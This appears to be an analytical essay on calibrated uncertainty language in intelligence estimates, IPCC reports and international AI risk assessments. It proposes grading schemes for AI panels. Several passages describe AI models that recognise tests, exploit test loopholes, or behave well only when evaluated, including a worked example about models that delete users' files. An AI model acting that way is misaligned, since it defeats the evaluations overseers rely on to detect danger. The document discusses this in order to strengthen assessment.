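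Many causal findings can never be scored. For example, no future event will settle whether people caused most of the warming since 1951. Scientists can gather more evidence, and a later assessment can agree with an earlier one, but both could be wrong. Conditional findings can be scored only if the condition is met.

American estimators ran into such difficulties decades ago. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, recalled that he had once tried to work out a batting average for the estimates and found it impossible. Mandel and Barnes managed it for a Canadian intelligence unit, but had to leave out most of its judgments:

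| Step | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Leave out explanations and conditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Leave out forecasts without a number, such as those with "could" or "might" | 1,943 |
| Leave out forecasts with an ambiguous outcome | 1,562 |
| Leave out team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The unit's accuracy is therefore known for 39% of its judgments. A quarter of all its judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of an event, and the study does not show how accurate those were.

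### Intelligence forecasts

The 1,514 forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, they gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

In 94% of cases, the analysts either gave an event a probability above 50% and it happened, or gave it 50% or less and it did not. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving the overall rate of such events as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

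The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought probable happened more often than they said, and those they thought improbable happened less often. The typical gap between stated and actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes reduced it to 4.6 points afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. They advised other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own records.

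The analysts were more underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that people who must defend a forecast to managers and sceptical clients become careful. The analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60%, so they were not simply choosing the middle of the scale.

Barnes had promoted the use of numbers in this unit, so he was again assessing his own project. But two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. When Mandel and Barnes restored the ambiguous and unnumbered forecasts with neutral values, the Brier score stayed below 0.10.

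A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and the researchers translated into numbers. It again found good calibration and some underconfidence. However, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts lost much of their accuracy if readers interpreted the words in their own way, as readers did in the experiments with IPCC terms.

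American results are more mixed. Miller (2021) examined estimates from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct, but the early ones were poor. Kent's Board of National Estimates was responsible for them. The figures come from the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*:

| Forecast probability | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
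|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the early years, the estimators were wrong more often than right when they were certain. Miller thinks they improved by learning from their failures. New reconnaissance satellites are a less convincing explanation, because they mostly watched countries other than those for which the estimates improved. The estimators also didn't protect themselves by becoming vaguer. They wrote 54 assessments that were too vague to score, and the share of such assessments was slightly lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s.

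*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) covers 41 American reports published between 2012 and 2014. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability they seemed to give each of 99 events. Calibration was poor. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70%, only eight happened.

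Those reports may not account for all of the error. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Stastny and Lehner had also written many of the questions themselves, to make them precise. In their fictional illustration, a report warns that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia, and the question asks whether 100 people will die within a week. A reader could easily overestimate that probability. But the forecasts were no more accurate on the 28 questions that stayed closer to the reports' wording.

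*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by far the largest test, found severe overconfidence. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments. Each answered 30 to 40 questions, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, whether they answered in words or numbers.

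The officials gave quick answers to a survey, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, and managers and often colleagues reviewed their drafts. Specialist knowledge and review may explain much of the difference, although nobody has tested the same people under both conditions. Experts on an assessment panel who are writing down their first private estimates may resemble the officials. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so a panel would have time to train its members before asking them for numbers.

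### The IPCC's missing scorecard

Nobody seems to have published a comparable scorecard for the IPCC's likelihood terms. Many of its projections concern the middle or end of this century, and many apply only if emissions follow a particular path.

The findings also depend on one another. If the planet warms faster than scientists expect, findings about heat waves, sea ice and rainfall may all prove wrong. By the formula for studies with correlated errors, 200 findings with a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. An auditor could still start with findings about periods that have already ended, but should not expect a firm verdict soon.

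Even when a finding cannot be scored, an auditor can track it from one report to the next. If a confidence level describes how far new evidence might change a finding, high-confidence findings should need fewer revisions than medium-confidence ones. An auditor could test this by looking for the Sixth Assessment Report's counterpart to every graded finding in the Fifth, and counting how many the IPCC reversed or substantially changed at each confidence level.

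Anyone measuring how often the IPCC revises its findings would first need a rule for what counts as a revision. In 2013 the IPCC gave climate sensitivity a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, both with high confidence. The new range is half as wide but lies entirely inside the old one, so it refines the earlier estimate without contradicting it. The count would also have to draw on the full chapters, since few low-confidence findings reach the summaries. A low revision rate could also reflect authors' reluctance to overturn findings that their predecessors held with high confidence.

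No one seems to have counted how often findings at each confidence level are later revised, and the intelligence studies did not compare confidence levels either. It is reasonable to expect high-confidence findings to last longer, but a government has no measured revision rate to rely on.

### Whether the IPCC is too cautious

Without a record of how often graded statements prove right, critics have looked for bias in the wording. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up no more than 8% in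 any part of the volume.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues attribute this conservative tone to the complexity of the research, politically motivated challenges, and the IPCC's guidelines, which ask authors to report every source of uncertainty and the improbable extremes.

But the caution may simply reflect the evidence. Scientists agree about the cause of global warming, while most of the 3,191 terms apply to more detailed findings, about which they know less. The IPCC used its highest confidence level and second-strongest likelihood term for the central finding, that humans influence the climate, according to a table of core conclusions by Herrando-Pérez and colleagues.

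Counting probability terms does not show how strong they should have been. "Likely" was the right word if 70% of the findings it described came true, but too weak if 95% did. The Canadian study could detect underconfidence only because it had data on the outcomes.

Leaving a danger out of an assessment can matter more than choosing a weak word for it. O'Reilly describes how the IPCC's 2007 report left out an assessment of rapid ice flow from the polar ice sheets, although it noted the omission. An engineer who built a levee for the middle of the report's range for sea-level rise could have built it too low.

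### Bargaining over the words

Governments can also change the wording when they approve a summary line by line. O'Reilly used the daily record in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin to examine the two-week online meeting in July and August 2021 at which governments approved the physical science summary of the Sixth Assessment Report.

Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, intervened on uncertainty language more persistently than any other country. It objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline finding on human influence. India added that confidence differed between atmosphere, ocean and land. The co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that the finding was a statement of fact and that the authors agreed. The delegates kept the word but applied it to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system".

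In another paragraph, Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the word "main" and opposed "dominant" because "dominant" was not part of the IPCC's calibrated language. It also argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely", not "very likely", although the IPCC's term for a probability above 50% is "more likely than not".

Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that the land would go on warming more than the ocean, rather than stating it as fact. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming.

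O'Reilly considers some of this cynical. A delegation can hold up a meeting for hours by asking which calibrated term applies to an ordinary adjective, while appearing to defend scientific precision. But the scheme also helped the authors defend their wording, because they could point to the evidence behind a term, as they did with Germany. In these examples, the changes to the text were small.

More may be lost before the meeting starts. O'Reilly reports, partly from Janzwood's interviews, that authors judge some findings too contentious to survive it and keep them in the main report or the technical summary, which governments examine less closely. These decisions don't appear in the record of the meeting, but an assessment body could disclose them by publishing a list of the high-confidence findings that authors left out of the summary, with a reason for each.

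### False alarms and missed warnings

The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a disaster that then happens receives a penalty of 0.81, and so does one who gives a 90% chance of a disaster that doesn't happen. For people who rely on the forecasts, a missed disaster and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

Suppose evacuating a town below a volcano costs €2 million and would prevent €50 million of harm if the volcano erupted. The town should evacuate if the chance of an eruption is above 4% (2 ÷ 50).

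| True chance | Published chance | What the town does | Expected cost | Expected cost of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Stays | €5 million | €2 million |
| 2% | 10% | Evacuates | €2 million | €1 million |

Here the expected loss is €3 million from understating the risk and €1 million from overstating it. But if the town evacuates five times and nothing happens, many people may stay at home the sixth time, so a false alarm can do more harm than the table shows.

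Acting can be more dangerous than waiting, for example when a government goes to war because it wrongly believes that a neighbour is about to attack. Intelligence judgments seem particularly prone to this kind of error. The officials in the 2025 study were more overconfident about statements they thought true than about those they thought false. Of the 32 American predictions in 1957 and 1958 that a country would seek nuclear weapons, 44% were correct, compared with 64% of the 11 predictions that a country would not.

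Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence, because it makes an agency's judgments more error-prone than the agency admits. That may be true on average, but it does not justify publishing a probability other than the one forecasters believe. If volcanologists publish 10% when they believe 2%, they have made the town's decision for it and misled a hospital for which moving patients is itself dangerous. Policymakers who know that forecasts are adjusted this way may correct for it, perhaps by too much. Assessors should publish the probability they believe and describe the harm from each kind of error separately.

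### Forecasts of AI progress

So far, AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its standing panel was still underestimating it substantially.

An auditor can test such forecasts without any likelihood terms. If an expert's middle estimates are well calibrated, about half of the results should be higher and half lower. With ten independent benchmarks, eight or more results would then exceed the estimates only about 5% of the time. But benchmarks are far from independent, since one better model can raise the scores on all ten in the same month. A run of low forecasts may therefore come from one mistake about the general pace of progress.

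If a government relies on these forecasts to decide when safeguards must be ready, underestimating AI progress is like missing a warning. A panel could correct for this, as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts, by measuring its past error on benchmarks and raising its next benchmark forecasts accordingly. It could not apply the same correction to its estimates of catastrophe, because no catastrophe forecast for 2100 can be scored yet. An expert who underestimated how soon AI would solve a set of mathematics problems may also have underestimated how quickly developers would improve their safeguards.

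## How AI risk assessments word their findings now

An auditor can score a forecast of a benchmark result because it contains a number and usually a date, but findings about the risks of AI often contain neither. The International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations now provide such findings to governments. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the panel's reports begin by defining the words they use for uncertainty.

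### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for this report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They wanted a shared scientific account of what the most advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that can do many kinds of work.

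The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition (Bengio, 2025) came out in January. Because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a shorter update under the same title in October. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February and concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems.

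The introduction to the 2026 edition covers the edition's purpose, sources and chapters but does not define "likely" or "plausible". The October update ends with a list of definitions that includes "benchmark", "inference" and "control" but no terms for uncertainty.

The writers describe the evidence, sometimes in more detail than an IPCC summary would. In the update, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested", which is close to the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement". They also mark with an asterisk every reference published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors from such companies. The asterisks let readers see which claims depend on sources with an interest in the outcome.

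But these descriptions have no fixed order of strength. A reader cannot tell whether "preliminary" evidence is weaker than "mixed" or "early" evidence, or whether two chapter teams mean the same thing by "limited".

A single description of the evidence for a whole risk can also be misleading. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence. In the section on those harms, they say that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited. Both statements can be true, because there is good evidence that criminals use cloned voices to steal money but poor evidence of how often they do it. The two findings therefore need separate grades.

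The contributors said in January 2025 that they still disagreed on questions both large and small, and in 2026 that they differed on some points. Neither introduction lists the disagreements. Under the 2026 disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual contributor, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. An IPCC confidence level is the judgment of a particular author team. Someone would have to decide whose confidence such levels expressed before the AI report could use them.

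### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his co-writers built the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first.

The first edition had this problem. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, one that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. His note applied equally to all of those assessments. If each finding had carried a confidence level, readers would have had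 some idea which ones new evidence was most likely to change.

Graded findings are more useful when a government cannot wait for stronger evidence, because it then has to act on some weak evidence. It needs to know which findings are weak and whether a study that could strengthen them is due soon.

According to the 2026 executive summary, governments wanted a clear understanding of the risks so that institutions could "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Yet the summary describes each risk without giving its probability. Readers can't infer one from the choice of topics either, because Bengio and colleagues warn at the start of the risks chapter that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe.

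### Three findings from the 2026 report

All three of these findings come from the executive summary.

One finding is that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". If "likely" has its IPCC meaning, the probability is at least 66%, but on the American or British intelligence scale it could be as low as about 55%. The sentence also has no date, so it would be correct if the automation happened by 2030 or by 2070. And "a wide range" could mean a tenth of all office work or most of it. Using the IPCC's scale would clarify only the word "likely".

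The second finding, on AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, is that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Without the IPCC's rule for statements of plain fact, a reader can't tell whether the writers thought the evidence was overwhelming or simply left out a qualification. The next sentence gives some reason for doubt. It had become more common for models to recognise when someone was testing them, and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The writers may have had evidence that did not depend on such tests, but the summary does not show how strong it was.

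The third is about cyberattacks: "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain." This might mean that the chances are about even, that studies conflict, or that nobody knows enough to give odds. The October update suggests a mixture of the last two. In it, Bengio and colleagues explain that an attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to find and repair them all, but that an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each one. These arguments about how attacks work support opposite conclusions. A security minister would plan differently if the experts had instead measured the balance and found it even.

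### "Plausible" and the forecasters' numbers

The 2026 edition includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI in 2030. Progress might stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. Bengio and colleagues call all four "plausible".

The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so one reader may assume 25% for each and another may put 90% on continued progress. A government that needs to prepare mainly for the fastest scenario would act differently if that scenario had a 2% chance than if it had a 25% chance. The writers may be using "plausible" as Kent used "possible", for cases where the evidence doesn't support giving odds, but some odds were available for a closely related question.

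In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. It rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' median, since the experts' was already 20%, but the text refers only to "forecasters".

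The writers introduce these results by saying that experts disagree about whether automating AI research could greatly speed up progress. That is true, but it omits that both medians are in the IPCC's "unlikely" range, so the typical member of each group thought such a speed-up improbable. The same wording would be just as accurate if the medians had been 8% and 90%.

A forecast with numbers is also easier to prove wrong than a statement that progress might plausibly slow, continue or accelerate, which no result could contradict. The report cites experts who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By the middle of 2026, the best score on the test's first three tiers was 88%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on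 AI* (2026). The two sets of problems may not be identical, but the experts' middle estimate was almost certainly too low.

### Numbers that change within a report

An IPCC-style traceable account would also help readers check claims that appear more than once. In a key information box in the 2026 AI report's section on fake content, Bengio and colleagues write that "studies show" that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. In the main text, they attribute the estimate to one study. Anyone who read only the box would think several teams had confirmed the number.

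Another passage reports that the computing power needed to train AI to a given performance has been falling by a factor of about 3 a year, though the data cannot rule out anything from 2 to 6. It adds that progress at the upper end would let developers match today's capabilities in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. But a factor of 6 a year gives a reduction of about 1,300 times in four years (6⁴). A reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to an annual factor of about 1.8 to 3.2, which is the lower part of the estimate.

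The difference would matter a lot to a regulator enforcing a law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the computing power needed for the same capabilities falls 10-fold, the regulator may be able to adjust the limit every few years. With a 1,300-fold fall, many more organisations could soon train equally capable models below the limit. A record of the calculation would show whether the writers used the wrong annual rate or had another reason for their range.

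### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They must assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, document where scientists agree and disagree, and avoid prescribing policy. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

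The United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and completed its preliminary report in about three months. The report, including its chapters on the economy, security and human rights, uses no likelihood or confidence scale. In a disclaimer, the panel says that the report represents a "broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where it probably means "not unanimous".

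This disclaimer covers the whole report, so it would be accurate whether two members objected to a minor sentence about farming or fifteen rejected a central finding about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A panel whose job includes documenting disagreement could report it for each finding, at least where a substantial minority objects.

The strength of a claim also varies from one part of the report to another. In the summary, the panel writes that AI capabilities are improving rapidly and "in some areas accelerating". In the first chapter it writes that "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities", and in a later one it describes progress as "potentially accelerating". These sentences may be about slightly different things, but a reader who wants to know how sure the panel is could quote any of them. With a confidence scale, the editors would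 have had to notice the difference and choose between the wordings.

The panel's wording on elections also differs between chapters. In one chapter, it says there are documented cases in which deepfakes of candidates heavily influenced elections. In another, it describes several incidents and reports that experts dispute whether they amount to AI-enabled interference. One of these was the Romanian presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled, where a social media platform's role is among several contested factors. A politician is more likely to quote the first passage, though the second is the one that fulfils the panel's mandate.

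Words about time also cause problems. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel says, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Going from an eight-hour task to a four-week one (160 working hours) takes about 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. The panel states the condition clearly, but it could have given a range of dates instead of "soon".

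Even a forecast with an exact number can leave unclear what is being forecast. In the economics chapter, the panel cites a survey with a median forecast of 1.2% a year by 2030. It describes this as AI's contribution to American total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as the growth of total factor productivity, which would include improvements that have nothing to do with AI. A finance ministry needs to know which the panel means before it uses the figure.

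The panel comes closest to grading its evidence in a list of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

| Area | What the panel says is missing |
|---|---|
| Productivity of whole economies | Agreement on assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create |
| Jobs | A clear picture of the effects, especially for people early in their careers |
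| Chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups | An understanding of how large the risk is and when AI could contribute to a deliberate pandemic |
| Environment | Standard measurements over the whole life of AI systems |
| Supply chain | Further research into its full effects |
| Laws and other governance measures | Evidence of how well they work in practice |
| Individuals and society | Evidence of effects that build up over time |

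The list is useful because it gives reasons. Economists could run many more studies of individual workplaces and still disagree about productivity, because their forecasts depend on different assumptions. Governments could improve the environmental evidence much more directly, by requiring companies to measure energy and water use the same way.

But the list covers broad areas, and one area can contain findings of very different strength. It may be well established that a chatbot speeds up a certain writing task but unclear whether it will raise national output. The panel also presents its list as examples, so we can't assume it is confident about everything else. The list omits keeping AI agents under control, which the panel elsewhere calls an unsolved problem.

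The panel will publish a summary report every year and plans shorter briefs on particular subjects, including one on governance measures and how to evaluate them. It could test defined terms in a brief before using them in a full report.

### "Almost certainly" from a cyber security agency

The October update contains one prediction with a probability range. Bengio and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber threats, predicts that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. This range matches the top band of the British yardstick.

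This sentence is much more informative than "likely" in the 2026 summary because it gives a probability and a date, and a later reviewer could check whether attacks did become more effective. In the same paragraph of the update, the writers say that the time available to fix newly disclosed software flaws will "likely" shrink further. They give no range for "likely", so the reader has to guess how much less probable they think this is.

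The word "confidence" in the brackets is unfortunate, because the yardstick measures probability. Readers who know the IPCC's scheme might think it means the agency has excellent evidence. The agency may well have such evidence, but the update doesn't grade the evidence separately.

The prediction is also so broad that a high probability is easy to defend, since it would be true even if AI saved attackers only an hour a week. A company deciding how much to spend on its defences would learn more from a less certain statement about a specific outcome, such as the chance that successful attacks on hospitals would double by 2027. "Almost certainly" is consistent with the later finding that the balance between attackers and defenders remains uncertain, since both sides could improve.

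The update's own summary drops even the defined term. The box of key information says that national authorities expect AI to make cyber crime more accessible and effective "in the coming years", without the probability or date given in the original prediction. The sentence therefore looks like all those around it, which use undefined terms.

### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

International assessments depend heavily on what AI companies report about their own models. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues describe three cases from 2025, all to do with knowledge that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

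| Developer and model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | It could not establish that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, or rule out that further tests would show this | Applied "AI Safety Level 3" protections |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | It had no definitive evidence that the models could help novices create biological weapons, but could not rule it out | Applied "High capability" safeguards |
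| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning sign | Added restrictions on how people could use it |

AI Safety Level 3 means stronger security against theft of the model and limits on its use for weapons development. The label refers to the level of protection, not the probability that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's "High" has a similar role. Someone who reads it as a probability might wrongly conclude that OpenAI called a biological attack highly probable.

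"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable basis for a precaution. If a mistake could kill many people, a company should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before protecting against it. But the phrase gives readers the company's reason for acting and little information about the risk. A developer could use it truthfully whether it thought the chance was 0.1% or 60%. If the developer's estimate rose from one model to the next, it could use the same phrase for both, and outsiders would see no change.

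Whether a company says it cannot rule out a danger also depends on how well it tested. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first asks biologists to spend six months testing whether novices can complete each step in a laboratory with the model's help, and finds that they cannot. The second runs a written quiz for a week. Only the second would have to say that it could not rule out the danger, so a reader comparing the two statements might think the second company's model was more dangerous. A confidence grade next to the estimate would show that the second company had simply done less testing.

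Outsiders usually cannot check these judgments. The United Nations panel notes that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or external verification, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share. An assessment body should be slow to give companies' results high confidence until someone independent has repeated them, as with a drug manufacturer's own trials.

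When a developer does not define its verbal risk ratings, a change in rating may not show how much its estimate of the risk changed, or whether it changed. Suppose a developer rated a risk "very low" for one model and "low" for the next. Its estimate of the probability might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or from 1% to 10%. Its best estimate might also have stayed the same, with the higher rating chosen because the newer model could recognise tests, which made reassuring results less reliable. A regulator would ask for stronger safeguards if the model were more dangerous and for better tests if the tests were less reliable, but it could not tell from the ratings which had happened.

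## What a scheme for international AI assessments would need

If a developer gave a probability range and a separate confidence level, a regulator could tell whether a model was more dangerous or a test was less reliable. Several people have suggested that AI researchers or international panels adopt defined terms, but most of the advice to panels concerns who should write the reports and how often.

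### Proposals so far

The most specific proposal, *AIS terminology proposal* by the pseudonymous Egg Syntax (2024), suggests that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when they write about risk for the public. Climate scientists have used these terms through decades of controversy and refined the ones that proved unclear. The proposal also recommends printing a number or range after each term, as in "likely (75%)", which the experiments on readers support. It has no confidence scale, so readers couldn't tell whether "unlikely (10%)" was based on ten experiments or a guess.

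The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, looked at who should assess AI and found that the aims of an assessment conflict. For example, a report that relies on peer-reviewed research is more rigorous but misses the newest information, which companies hold. Carnegie therefore recommended several complementary efforts, including a series of United Nations reports with deep involvement from member states.

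While governments were still negotiating the design of the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended working groups that would report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. The reports would include all credible positions on an issue, partly to show how uncertain it was. But the proposal included neither a likelihood scale nor a confidence scale, so a minister who read four credible positions might assume that the evidence for each was equally good.

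The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) described a cheaper arrangement in which national governments do most of the data collection and analysis and the UN collates their reports, as the World Health Organization does for epidemic risks. Common definitions would matter even more under this arrangement, because the UN would have to compare one ministry's "high" risk with another's. A position paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), proposed that a leading machine-learning conference take on the work, with debate and uncertainty at its centre.

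The newest proposal comes closest to asking for both confidence grades and probability terms. A week after the UN panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked the panel to use "calibrated confidence and uncertainty language" to show readers how strong the evidence is for each position. They also asked it to publish how it assesses evidence, treats minority positions and defines consensus. They did not name a scale, but the panel could choose one for its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

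The IPCC's two scales would be a sensible starting point, because the same governments already receive reports that use them. But several features of AI evidence would make those scales hard to apply, so the panel would have to add to them.

### Results that age within months

*The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% to 88% in one year. If a panel had written with high confidence at the start of that year that AI could not solve most of these problems, the grade would have been right when the panel drafted the finding but wrong by the time many governments read it.

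Each grade needs a date and the names of the models tested. If the best model's time horizon is eight hours and that figure doubles every four to seven months, the best model a year later will have a time horizon of about 26 to 64 hours. "Eight hours (high confidence)" would still describe the tested model well, but not the newest one.

A panel should grade its confidence in a result about old models separately from its confidence that the result will hold for their successors. The inference from old models to new ones weakens as time passes, but the evidence about the old models remains as good as it was. For example, a panel could write, "The models released by March could not do this (high confidence). We have low confidence that this will still be true of new models at the end of the year."

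Findings that AI cannot do something go out of date faster than findings that it can. If one system has found a serious software flaw without help, that remains true whatever is released later, but the claim that no system can do it could become false with the next release. A panel could give claims that AI cannot do something a review date, and mark them as expired if nobody has checked them by then. The review dates could match the six-monthly updates that Morse and colleagues proposed.

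### Evidence that developers hold

Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them. They argued that the panel should explain how it corrects for this.

A company can mislead readers by publishing only its favorable results, even if they are all accurate. Suppose a safety test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time, so a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. The company runs five such tests and publishes one that the model passed. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model will pass at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Someone who sees only the published pass will think it is much stronger evidence than it is.

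The panel should therefore record, next to each grade, who ran the tests, who decided which results to release, and whether its members saw the full results. It could also limit the confidence it gives to reassuring findings:

| What the panel has seen | Highest confidence level for a reassuring finding |
|---|---|
| A company's summary of its own tests | Low |
| All the company's results, including those it did not publish | Medium |
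| Results that an independent team has repeated | High or very high |

These limits are suggestions, and a panel might reasonably set others. They should not apply in the same way to a company's admission that its safeguards failed as to its claim that its model is highly capable. The company had little to gain by inventing the failure, whereas the capability claim may also be good advertising.

Limits on membership help too. Morse and colleagues would keep people with current industry ties off the main expert committee but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20, because industry specialists know things that others do not. A company might let a few independent members inspect confidential results if they agreed not to publish them. The panel would learn more but, like an intelligence agency that cannot reveal its sources, could not give readers a full traceable account, and it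 should tell them so.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, and may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Climate researchers do not have this problem when they measure the temperature of the atmosphere.

Suppose that one in five models of a certain type would sometimes delete a user's files without permission. A test catches 90% of these models, and it never accuses a harmless one. If a model passes, the chance that it would delete files falls from 20% to

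(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

Now suppose that half of the models that delete files recognise the test and behave well, while the test still catches 90% of the others. A pass now leaves a 12% chance that the model would delete files. Repeating the test hardly helps, because the models that recognise it pass every time. Even after a thousand passes, the chance is about 11%.

A panel should grade "the model did not delete files in tests" separately from "the model will not delete files in use". The second grade can rise only with a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use, or tests that researchers have shown the model cannot tell from real use. If the panel counted the passes as a thousand pieces of consistent evidence, it would give a high confidence level for a poor reason. It could instead lower the rating when a test is unrealistic, as GRADE does for indirect evidence.

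Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Phillips notes that AI can memorise published solutions, so a panel should check whether the answers could have been in the model's training data before interpreting a high score. If the model behaved well, the panel should also first consider whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested.

### Outcomes that depend on policy

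The IPCC makes projections for several paths of greenhouse gas emissions, because it cannot know which path governments will choose. An AI panel could similarly estimate risks under different safeguards. For example, it might put the chance of a specific disaster by 2035 at 8% if developers keep their present safeguards and 2% if governments require independent testing.

If the panel thought that governments had a 75% chance of requiring the tests, it could combine the two figures into one:

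0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.5%

An insurer might want the combined figure, but it doesn't show the difference between 8% and 2%, which a minister needs when deciding whether to require the tests.

The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it could give a conditional estimate of what each of the two choices would probably lead to. That would not break the rule, because governments would still make the choice.

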